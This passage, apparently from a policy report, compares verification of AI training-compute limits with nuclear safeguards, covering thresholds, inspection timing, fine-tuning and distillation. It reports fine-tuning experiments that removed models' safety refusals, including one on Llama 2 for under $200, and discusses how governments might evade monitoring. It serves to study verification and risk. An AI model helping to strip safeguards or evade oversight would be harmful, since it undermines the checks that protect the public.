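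If six layers each had an even chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, about one violation in 64 would escape them all. Real layers are unlikely to be that independent, because a government that controls a building, its staff and the local chip factory could interfere with several of them together. Old chips in a hidden data centre are a problem for all the technical layers, because nobody can attach a sensor to a chip they have not found. Baker and colleagues also note that a cheater will exploit whichever task inspectors do worst. Excellent checks on declared runs would add little if undeclared chips remained easy to hide.

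They interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. But they expect that a determined government could evade the technical layers until substantially more research is done. The later work on power meters addresses part of one layer, and only in simulation.

### Inspection and secrecy

In the test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors looking for a secret test might also learn other things that the host wanted to hide. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses this episode to introduce Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument about why arms control is so rare. They argue that a country needs to see enough of its rival's activities to know that the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the country could exploit in a war. Often, any access that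 would satisfy one side is more than the other will accept.

The problem is worst when forbidden and permitted work happen in the same place. Daley cites a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large and fixed, and satellites can photograph them. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector trying to determine its use may also learn a company's trade secrets. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the United States rejected one proposed method for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. The convention still has no formal inspections, and defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme.

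An AI data centre is as easy to photograph as a missile silo, but its purpose is hard to determine because, like a fermenter, it has both civilian and military uses. The same chips may train a commercial model and analyse intelligence on the same day. Inspections could also expose sensitive information, such as which sites do military work and how quickly the country could bring more chips into use. Training transcripts are more sensitive still because they contain the model's weights. An inspector who copied the weights would have the model itself, whereas an inspector who learns how a missile works does not gain a missile.

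The usual approach is to tell the verifier only whether the developer complied. Shavit would have the developer hand over hashes of its training transcripts, which would prevent it from changing the transcripts later without revealing their contents. The full transcripts would go only to a small group of chips that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. These chips would check the transcripts against the hashes, repeat the sampled pieces of training, test the model and report whether it passed.

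Baker and colleagues suggest how two rivals could come to trust such a place. The verifier would supply and operate the chips so that it could trust the result. The inspected party would control the room around them and check everything that left it. If only the word "pass" or "fail" leaves the room, it would be very hard to smuggle out a model. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted a related technology with Anthropic, running confidential safety tests on chips that keep each side's data from the other. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of this technology.

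This resembles the warhead instruments that display only "yes" or "no", but an AI test requires far more complicated hardware than a radiation measurement, so there are more places to hide something.

Daley uses "filterability" for the general requirement that the inspected party be able to check what inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told. Recent research has measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that this would work against a government. Even if a laboratory passes every check, the results may reveal how often it trains new models, particularly if a rival combines them with satellite images and news of hiring. The rival can also store the results and analyse them again years later with better AI.

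Daley fears that this could become a cycle. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. This raises doubts in the other country, where opponents of the agreement use them to demand more access, which makes the first country more afraid. Better detection methods may not break the cycle if they also make spying easier. This is only an argument, and New START is evidence against it, since the United States and Russia let each other inspect their missiles for years.

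Countries could limit the problem by starting with methods that reveal little. A power meter shows roughly when a data centre is training a model without revealing the data or the weights. In Daley's example of an agreement between the United States and China, a joint body compares reports of chip use with the chip inventory and asks for further access only if it finds a discrepancy. Daley also wants both countries to test such methods together before they negotiate. Scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, much longer than Daley thinks an AI agreement can wait.

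## How large a run matters and how soon it must be caught

Inspectors cannot plan their work until somebody decides how large a forbidden training run must be to matter and how soon they must find it. The IAEA has had working answers to the equivalent questions about nuclear material since around 1980. AI negotiators could ask the same questions, but their answers would be very different.

### What 8 kilograms of plutonium means

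The IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures include metal that bomb-makers lose while shaping the parts. Moore (2025) warns in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* against reading them as the least a bomb could contain. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the bomb-maker, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued for values about one-eighth of the IAEA's.

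Physics limits the size of this disagreement. The amount of material a bomb needs depends on how readily the atoms split, which never changes, and on how well the designer uses the metal. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, gives the environmental group's estimates for a bomb of 20 kilotons, roughly the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki. A builder with little technical skill would need about 6 kilograms of plutonium or 16 of highly enriched uranium, and a very skilled one about 3 or 5. Skill therefore changes the amount by a factor of only two or three, and whatever figure negotiators pick will mean much the same thing in fifty years.

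The IAEA has not changed its values since 1980, partly because of physics and partly because of money and politics. Many experts consider the figure for plutonium too high, but Moore points out that if the agency halved it, it would need to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so member states treat any change as a political matter.

### Five lines drawn in FLOP

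The highest compute threshold now in law or proposed is 10,000 times the lowest. The costs below again assume that chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed and cost $2 per chip-hour.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | What happens above it | Cost of a run this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2025 draft treaty | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run | $14,000 |
| 10^23 | 2025 draft treaty | Ban on further training of an existing model | $140,000 |
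| 10^24 | 2025 draft treaty | Ban on all training | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Extra duties for the developer | $14 million |
| 10^26 | California | Extra duties for the developer | $140 million |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic" risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers above that threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Neither law limits the size of the models developers may train, so a badly chosen threshold mostly results in too much or too little paperwork.

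*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has to set its limit more carefully because it would ban training runs above it. It acknowledges that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP is a cautious guess, about a third of the 3×10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025.

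Even the unit, the FLOP, has to be defined, which isn't necessary for kilograms of uranium. Chips can do more operations per second if they use less precise numbers, so a developer could argue about what counts as one FLOP. The draft would convert everything to a standard precision or count the raw operations, whichever gives the higher total.

A closer nuclear parallel may be the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which the draft cites as a precedent. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union needed a limit and agreed on that one, although the number has no special physical significance. A compute threshold is similarly arbitrary, with the added problem that the capability a given amount of compute can produce changes every year.

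### How a threshold decays

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. A limit of H FLOP then allows, after t years, models that would once have taken

H × g^t

To hold capability where it was, the limit would have to fall to H / g^t. The draft treaty uses a g of 3, from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would develop as follows:

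| Years from now | What the limit allows, in today's FLOP | Limit that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7×10^26 | 3.7×10^23 |
| 5 | 2.4×10^27 | 4.1×10^22 |

After three years, a developer could stay within the EU's compute threshold and still train a model that would once have required well over California's. After five years, the EU threshold would allow a model that would once have required nearly five times the compute used to train Grok 4.

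The result depends heavily on g, which nobody knows precisely. After three years, a limit is 8 times looser if g is 2 and 125 times looser if g is 5. An estimate from 2024 also does not account for later changes in how developers train models.

Much larger figures are in circulation, but they measure the cost of using a model, not the compute needed to train one. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance falls about 73-fold a year. It falls partly because chips improve and partly because developers make models smaller. They often train a small model on far more text than would be efficient if training were the only expense, because a small model is cheaper to run. The cost of use can therefore fall while training compute rises. Putting 73 into the formula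 would imply that in three years a training run within a 10^25 FLOP limit could achieve what now takes 4×10^30 FLOP, thousands of times more than any known run.

An average rate also hides sudden jumps. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. That is nearly two years of ordinary progress. Negotiators could plan for a steady decline, but an advance like this might make a limit obsolete before inspectors had heard of it.

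The size of a run may already be a weaker guide to a model's capability than lawmakers assumed. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models, including some that pushed the frontier, took no more than 10^26 FLOP. By size alone they fall outside California's definition, so a threshold chosen to catch frontier models has missed several of them. This does not measure g, since companies differ in many ways.

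### Whether to raise the limit or lower it

The threshold in the EU's law dates from 2023, and many people agree that it is out of date, but not all of them want to move it in the direction the formula suggests. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to doing so by April 2026, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The EU has since amended the Act. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the main changes include a delay to the rules for "high-risk" systems, which are a separate category.

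The purpose of a threshold determines whether it should rise or fall over time. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. A law meant to watch only the few most advanced models may therefore need a rising threshold. But if a certain capability is dangerous whoever has it, the threshold has to fall as that capability takes less compute to reach. Baker wanted an international threshold to fall in this way, so that it would keep covering high-risk development as algorithms improved. It therefore makes little sense to copy a threshold from a law about industry leaders into an agreement to prevent dangerous models, or the other way around.

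Lowering a limit burdens honest developers. Under the draft treaty, anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to hand over the training code, give officials supervised access to the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run could use only techniques from an approved list. A hospital spending $14,000 to train a model to read X-rays could face these rules unless it qualified for one of the draft's exemptions for medicine and other safe uses. A companion version, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, is more lenient because 30 days without a reply counts as approval, though officials could extend that period.

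MIRI chose 10^22 partly to avoid restricting hobbyists. The draft allows people to keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored data centres. Its calculation assumes low-precision arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed. On those assumptions, 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10^24. Two years is a reasonable safety margin today. But if the compute needed for the same result keeps falling threefold a year, in a little over four years the same 16 chips will produce in a week what now takes them two years.

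The limit on unmonitored chips would then have to come down too. The draft mentions 8 H100s as a possible next step, though it says even a limit of 16 would likely be hard to enforce. If the trend continued long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and the draft questions whether monitoring them would be possible or desirable. This is its main reason for restricting research into better algorithms.

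Lowering the limit would also increase the number of inspections. By Shavit's formula, catching runs of 10^22 FLOP anywhere among the world's 20.2 million AI chips would take about 12.6 million inspections a month, so inspectors might as well monitor every chip continuously.

Each change would also need someone's approval. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the change needs the consent of an executive council on which the United States and China would each have a veto. The IAEA's members have not changed their own figure in 45 years, so it is hard to be confident that two rivals would tighten theirs every year. A treaty could instead make the limit fall automatically unless both sides agreed to stop it. They would then have to negotiate g only once, before signing, but would probably choose the wrong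 value.

### How soon nuclear inspectors have to notice

A country that steals plutonium must still make it into parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts, and calls this the conversion time. As a worst case, it assumes the country has already built the workshops, tested the process and made every other part of the bomb. The inspection goals below come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary.

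| Material | Conversion time | Detect a loss within |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxide or another pure compound | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency can wait longer in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material, and it now draws up a separate plan for each country.

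Cochran considers 7 to 10 days a realistic estimate of the time a bomb-maker needs, because American workers in 1945 finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The detection goal of one month, which is longer than that, puzzled Cochran. Even a month leaves little time for diplomacy, because the agency's staff would have to write a report and its board would have to consider it before the matter went to the UN Security Council. According to Cochran, inspectors also visited less often than the goals required, because money was short and member states resisted.

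Nuclear safeguards do not fully meet their own standard of timeliness. Late detection is still valuable, because even if a country secretly takes enough plutonium for one bomb and builds it before being caught, other governments can try to stop it from making a second.

### A month is too long for a training run

Fine-tuning is the nearest equivalent to conversion for a model. It may take weeks, but the weights do not have to stay where inspectors can find them. Copying a terabyte takes about 13 minutes on an ordinary data-centre link, and the developer can then finish fine-tuning elsewhere on fewer chips.

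The large training run is the slow part of making a model, and any useful warning has to come during it. The time inspectors have depends on the compute limit and the size of the data centre. With 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak, a developer that has just reached a limit of 10^26 FLOP needs another 29 days to reach twice the limit. It needs about three days if the limit is 10^25, and seven hours if it is the draft treaty's 10^24.

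Monthly inspections might suit the first case but would be useless in the last. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of chips within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. In that time, a developer that was exactly at the limit when they landed could reach well over twice the limit. A lower threshold covers weaker models but leaves inspectors less time to stop a large data centre from crossing it.

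### Catching a run before it ends

Shavit's basic guarantee covers only training runs that reach at least twice the limit, H. In Shavit's examples, inspectors catch these runs within 30 days of their end.

The factor of two is needed because only hashes logged after the run passes H count as evidence. If the run ends just after passing H, hardly any chips will have logged a hash in that time. A run that continues to 2H does as much computation after passing H as before, so there is a reasonable chance that some chips will log a hash in the second half.

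Shavit is not very worried about the runs this misses, because doubling the compute improves a model only modestly. The decay formula supports this. If g is 3, a cheat who doubles the compute gains about as much as an honest developer would by waiting eight months for better algorithms.

The 30 days are a bigger problem because the developer may have had the finished weights for weeks by the time inspectors find the hash. Shavit proposes aiming at a fraction of H and examining chips continually instead of once a month. For example, inspectors might look for runs that have reached a quarter of the limit, and so find them while their size is still legal.

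Catching a run early only works if the agreement also requires developers to declare runs below the limit. Otherwise, finding a run at a quarter of the limit is not evidence of a violation. The EU and California each set a single threshold, but the draft treaty sets two, requiring approval for runs above 10^22 and banning those above 10^24. An unapproved run would therefore break the treaty's rules at a hundredth of the size at which the ban applies.

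If Shavit's developer has 100,000 H100s and does a run of about 10^25 FLOP over 30 days, inspectors who examine 62 chips at the end of the month have a 90 per cent chance of catching it. If they instead spread the 62 inspections over the month, about two a day, their chance of having caught the run is about 25 per cent after ten days, 59 per cent after twenty and 80 per cent by the end. This assumes that any hash from the run counts as evidence because the developer never declared it. The final figure is below 90 per cent because many of the chips the inspectors examine early have not yet logged anything.

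Inspectors would have to examine about 16 chips a day to have a 90 per cent chance of catching the run by the tenth day. That seems manageable for a single developer. Chips could also log hashes more often, but each time a chip pauses to do so, it may hold up all the others in the run.

No amount of sampling would let inspectors stop a run that goes from 10^24 to 2×10^24 in seven hours on all 100,000 chips. If each chip logs a hash every ten days on average, about 2,900 chips would record the illegal part of the run. Inspectors would easily find the evidence on their next visit, but the model would already be finished.

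Another part of Shavit's design might be fast enough. A chip could sign each hash, send it straight to a server that the verifier trusts, and wait for a reply before continuing, rather than storing the hash until an inspector comes. In the seven-hour example, the server would receive a hash about every nine seconds. The verifier would still have to ask the developer what each hash came from, but a developer who gave no good answer would at least attract attention the same day. Shavit doubts that these reports would be enough against a government, which could tamper with its own chips because it has unlimited physical access to them. Inspectors would therefore have to keep visiting to look for damage. Some secure data centres also have no connection to the outside, so their chips could not send the reports.

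Daley argues that an agreement that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." Daley wants reports from chips during training, a quick procedure for demanding an explanation, and penalties agreed in advance, such as tighter inspections or a suspension of market access.

Detection that comes too late to stop a violation can still deter one. A company that expects to pay a large fine next month has good reason not to cheat today, and Shavit's design is aimed at parties that will cheat only if they can hide it. Late detection is much less likely to deter a government that believes the model will give it a lasting advantage. It may even encourage others to cheat. Baker points out that countries have more reason to break an agreement first if they doubt they would find out about a violation in time.

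Faster detection doesn't help against a government that stops hiding. If it expelled the inspectors, everyone would know at once, and the time left to respond would depend on how long the training took. The largest known data centre has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. If a single run could use all of it at 40 per cent of peak, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about four days and match the training compute of Grok 4 in three weeks. That is about as long as the IAEA assumes it takes to turn plutonium into bomb parts, and diplomats would find it no easier to respond in that time.

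The draft treaty acknowledges that keeping the chips makes this breakout time short. It estimates that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. It would still keep the chips so that people could go on using existing models, but it would gather the chips in fewer places, where other countries could more easily monitor or disable them.

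## Fine-tuning and other further training

Under a ban on large training runs, owners could still train their existing models further. If a little further training can turn a permitted model into a dangerous one, inspectors who watch only the large runs will miss the change. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with reactor fuel, but they can calculate how big the problem is.

### How much work is left after reactor fuel

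The work of enriching uranium depends on how much goes in, how much comes out, and how enriched each part is:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

F, P and T are the kilograms of feed, enriched product and tails, the depleted uranium left over. Lowercase f, p and t are the shares of uranium-235 in each. V measures how well separated the two isotopes are. It is zero for an even mixture and rises as either isotope becomes purer. The formula adds the separation in the product and tails, then subtracts the separation already in the feed. Since centrifuges only sort atoms, the amounts of feed and tails can be calculated from the amount of product and the three shares: F = P × (p − t) / (f − t), and T = F − P.

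Making 1 kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium (0.711 per cent), with 0.3 per cent left in the tails, takes 218 kilograms of feed and 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 = 193 separative work units (SWU). Starting from 4.5 per cent reactor fuel takes only 21 kilograms of feed and 60 SWU, because whoever made the fuel has already done the other 133 SWU, or 69 per cent of the work.

The table shows the same calculation for 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA's significant quantity, contained in uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The last column assumes a very small plant that does 5,000 SWU a year, and excludes the time its operator would need to rearrange the centrifuges.

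| Starting material | Uranium needed (kg) | Share of work already done | Work left (SWU) | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 | 0% | 5,360 | 13 months |
| 4.5% enriched | 593 | 69% | 1,660 | 4 months |
| 20% enriched | 126 | 90% | 510 | 5 weeks |
| 60% enriched | 42 | 98% | 130 | 9 days |

Enriching reactor fuel to weapons grade is a short step, so inspectors cannot wait for a state to begin it. They weigh and seal cylinders of reactor fuel, even though the fuel could never explode, because if a state diverted it, most of the enrichment needed for a weapon would already be done.

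A base model, which has had only pre-training, is in a similar position to partly enriched uranium. Its developer has done the slow and conspicuous part, and anyone with the weights can start from there. But nobody can calculate how much work remains, because nobody can say in advance what a model needs to become dangerous. Inspectors also cannot count the model's copies, and its owner can train one copy for medicine and another for cyberattacks.

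### What further training costs

xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4, the largest known training run, according to a report cited in Ord (2025), *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Ord puts the post-training at about 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole model is 5×10^26 FLOP, half of which would be 2.5×10^26. By either figure, the further training was about as large as the biggest complete training runs of early 2025.

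DeepSeek spent far less on turning a base model into R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, than on V3, the model family R1 came from. In a paper in *Nature* that September, the company put the cost of R1's further training at $294,000, for 147,000 hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Pre-training and finishing V3 had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours and $5.6 million. V3 therefore took about 95 per cent of the combined chip time, a higher share than the share of the work for weapons-grade uranium that goes into reaching reactor grade. If the chips ran at 20 to 40 per cent of their peak speed, R1's further training took between 1×10^23 and 2×10^23 FLOP.

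Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves with much less compute than the original training took. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. At $2 per chip-hour, $200 buys about 1.4×10^20 FLOP. Meta trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, which by the usual approximation took 8.4×10^23 FLOP, about 6,000 times as much.

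Further training has therefore used between a six-thousandth of the original training compute and an equal amount. The largest runs should worry a verifier least, because a reinforcement learning run of 10^26 FLOP needs as many chip-hours as a pre-training run of that size. Inspectors can look for both in the same data centres, although reinforcement learning looks more like inference from outside. If developers keep moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, a base model will be further from a finished product, and finishing it will take more training that inspectors could notice.

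Ord doubts that this shift has improved capability much so far. Grok 4's performance did not seem to improve significantly despite the extra compute, perhaps because reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to train a frontier model. Ord calls this evidence inconclusive, and it rests on a single model from 2025. If Ord is right, developers can gain little capability within a compute limit on further training, but one who finds a more efficient method will gain far more within the same limit.

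### Adding capability and redirecting it

The fine-tuning in the $200 experiment made Llama 2 give answers that its safety training had suppressed, but it added no knowledge that the model didn't already have. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, by contrast, made a model much better at mathematics and programming. A verifier has to treat these cases differently, because adding a capability usually takes more compute than redirecting an existing one, which can take almost none.

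OpenAI tested both before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers a skilled attacker who has good training software and a chip budget of at least a million dollars but cannot afford to train such a model from scratch. At $2 per chip-hour, a million dollars buys about 7×10^23 FLOP, roughly a seventh of the estimated 5×10^24 FLOP used to train the whole model.

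Redirecting the model cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a test of general scientific knowledge.

Adding capability was harder. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on biology problems and taught it to use a web browser better. Its scores on many biology tests rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on all the others. The two models scored about the same on a set of outside tests. The trained model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

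The training barely improved the model's cybersecurity skills. After practising on 264 hacking challenges, it did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error. It could not complete any of the attacks on simulated computer networks without hints. Most of its failures had little to do with security and came from managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and giving up too soon. It had already had extensive training in these general skills.

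According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even after this training the model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in biology or cybersecurity. For biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

This is fairly good evidence that the original training limits what an attacker can do later. The attackers here had OpenAI's own training methods and still added little. But OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, and Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have underestimated the danger. They used small sets of practice problems, gave the model only simple tools, and did not try more pre-training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

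R1 seems to suggest the opposite, since DeepSeek got a large improvement for about 5 per cent of the chip time. The starting points explain much of the difference. DeepSeek began with a base model, while gpt-oss had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. Further training adds most where the developer has not already done it, so others can improve a base model released without any post-training more than they can improve a finished one, even if the finished one scores higher at release.

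Each new open-weight model can also raise the level of capability that an attacker can reach by fine-tuning. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Ergo scored 74.2 per cent on a public coding test, ahead of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. It was well behind Opus on a scientific computing test (21.3 per cent against 61.2) and on Amazon's private coding tasks (65.4 against 85.3). Still, an attacker today would start from a far better model than gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level if progress continued.

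*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would require this kind of worst-case fine-tuning before any open release. A developer would have to assess the whole range of models that others might make from its weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also stresses acting before release, since nobody can undo a release. A company that keeps its weights private and sells fine-tuning as a service can at least inspect the customer's data, but researchers have also used such a service to remove a closed model's protections.

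Developers can also filter the pre-training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, so that later training has nothing to redirect. OpenAI cut several sources of biology data roughly in half for gpt-oss, which made no obvious difference to its biology scores. Stricter filtering may work better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested filtering on models that work with proteins in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Filtering weakened the targeted capability and left others largely intact, but its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. AISI notes that undoing filtering often takes significantly more compute than undoing protections added after pre-training.

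Filtering the training data suits a verifier better than most safeguards because it happens during the large run, which inspectors are already watching. They could check the list of training data for forbidden material. If someone later used a large amount of compute to restore the knowledge, inspectors would have another run to detect. But restoring it may not take a large run, because a cost "significantly more" than $200 may still be very low.

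### Distillation

A developer can also get capable weights by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model, or teacher, answers many questions or demonstrates tasks. The developer keeps the good outputs and trains the weaker model, or student, to produce similar ones. The student learns from worked solutions instead of discovering them by trial and error.

DeepSeek compared the two methods in its January 2025 paper on R1, using a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition. After training on R1's answers instead, the same starting model solved 72.6 per cent. The second method worked much better, but somebody first had to pay to train R1.

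Training the student can take very little computing power. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. If each example had 2,000 tokens, going through them once would take about 10^19 FLOP, equivalent to seven hours on one H100. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on whoever makes the next advance.

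Distillation became an open dispute between the United States and China in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, through millions of requests, often sent through resellers that concealed who was asking. They acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale, to the breach of the American companies' terms, and to how central they believe distillation is to the Chinese companies' work. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

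The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data. This is a reasonable objection to any published training cost, including the $294,000 for R1. But the advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models used to train V3 and R1, and these came out months after the original V3 and R1. They could have contributed only to later versions, so the list does little to explain how DeepSeek trained the originals so cheaply.

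China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also accused the United States of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry called the advisory a smear.

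The documents Reuters reviewed describe Chinese researchers and companies training models on American outputs, but people disagree about how much this has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap between the two countries' models is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and gave as much weight to better engineering, algorithms and data. The outside evidence does not settle the matter, because nobody has published what the Chinese models would have been like without the American data.

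For a verifier, the amount of compute matters more than the dispute over terms of use. Suppose a company collects 10 billion tokens of output from a teacher model and uses them once to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion weights for each token. This would take roughly 2×10^21 FLOP, or about $3,000 of chip time, which is below every proposed compute threshold. Training a competent student model from scratch still takes a large run, but a verifier may not detect the step that brings it closer to the teacher.

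The teacher's owner is better placed to notice distillation because it can see which accounts send unusual numbers of requests. The agencies recommend that companies look for such patterns and share what they find. They also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. These measures depend on a private company watching its own customers, so they don't work if the teacher is an open-weight model that the distiller runs privately.

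Distillation is a bigger threat to an agreement that tries to keep some countries behind than to one that stops every country at the same level. A student model usually falls short of its teacher, and Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. So if no new frontier models appeared, distillation would mainly help others catch up with existing ones.

One exception is when a developer uses a model to train its successor. A model often produces a better answer when it uses more compute on a problem. The developer can train the model to produce those answers quickly, then repeat the process with the newly trained model. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on data from many runs of o1. Nobody knows how far this cycle can go. Ord considers outcomes ranging from making up for slower progress in pre-training to a form of self-improvement.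 Producing the answers would probably take far more compute than training on them, so an inspector who counted only the training would miss most of the compute used.

### Rules on modified models

Lawmakers and treaty drafters have tried three ways of applying compute thresholds to further training. The European Commission compares the compute used in further training with that used in the original run, California adds the two together, and MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate limit for further training.

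In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set an indicative test for when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act. The modification must use more than a third of the compute used in the original training. If the modifier can't find or estimate that figure, the test uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The duties cover only the modification, so a small company that modifies a large company's model does not have to document the large company's work.

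Very little further training uses a third of the compute that went into the original model. Even another company repeating R1's reinforcement learning on V3 would have fallen well short. For a model the size of Grok 4, a third would be about 1.7×10^26 FLOP, costing more than $230 million. A regulator also cannot tell from the modified weights how much compute was used, so it would have to ask the modifier for records. If the original took 3×10^24 FLOP, a third of that would keep 1,000 H100s busy for a month. The chips' owner would know about this, but satellite images probably would not show it. The rule works for companies that answer the regulator's questions, but it was never meant to detect a government hiding a weapon.

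California's law counts the compute used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that used 6×10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 5×10^25 for reinforcement learning would pass the threshold of 10^26, though neither stage does so alone. This is sensible because half of a model's compute may come after pre-training. Developers must also publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version of a frontier model.

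The law defines a frontier developer by the compute it has used or intends to use, so it appears to leave out someone who downloads a very large model and trains it a little further. To check one developer's total, a verifier would need the records of every training stage and a way to link them. Shavit's training transcripts could provide the link, since the last weights of one stage should be the first weights of the next. Without them, the state depends mainly on the company's own figures and on employees to alert it when those figures are false.

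MIRI's rule is the only outright ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would forbid post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for other training. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so a developer could not avoid the lower limit by calling the work further pre-training. MIRI explains that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many are open-weight models that nobody can withdraw, but MIRI thinks large modifications to them can be prevented.

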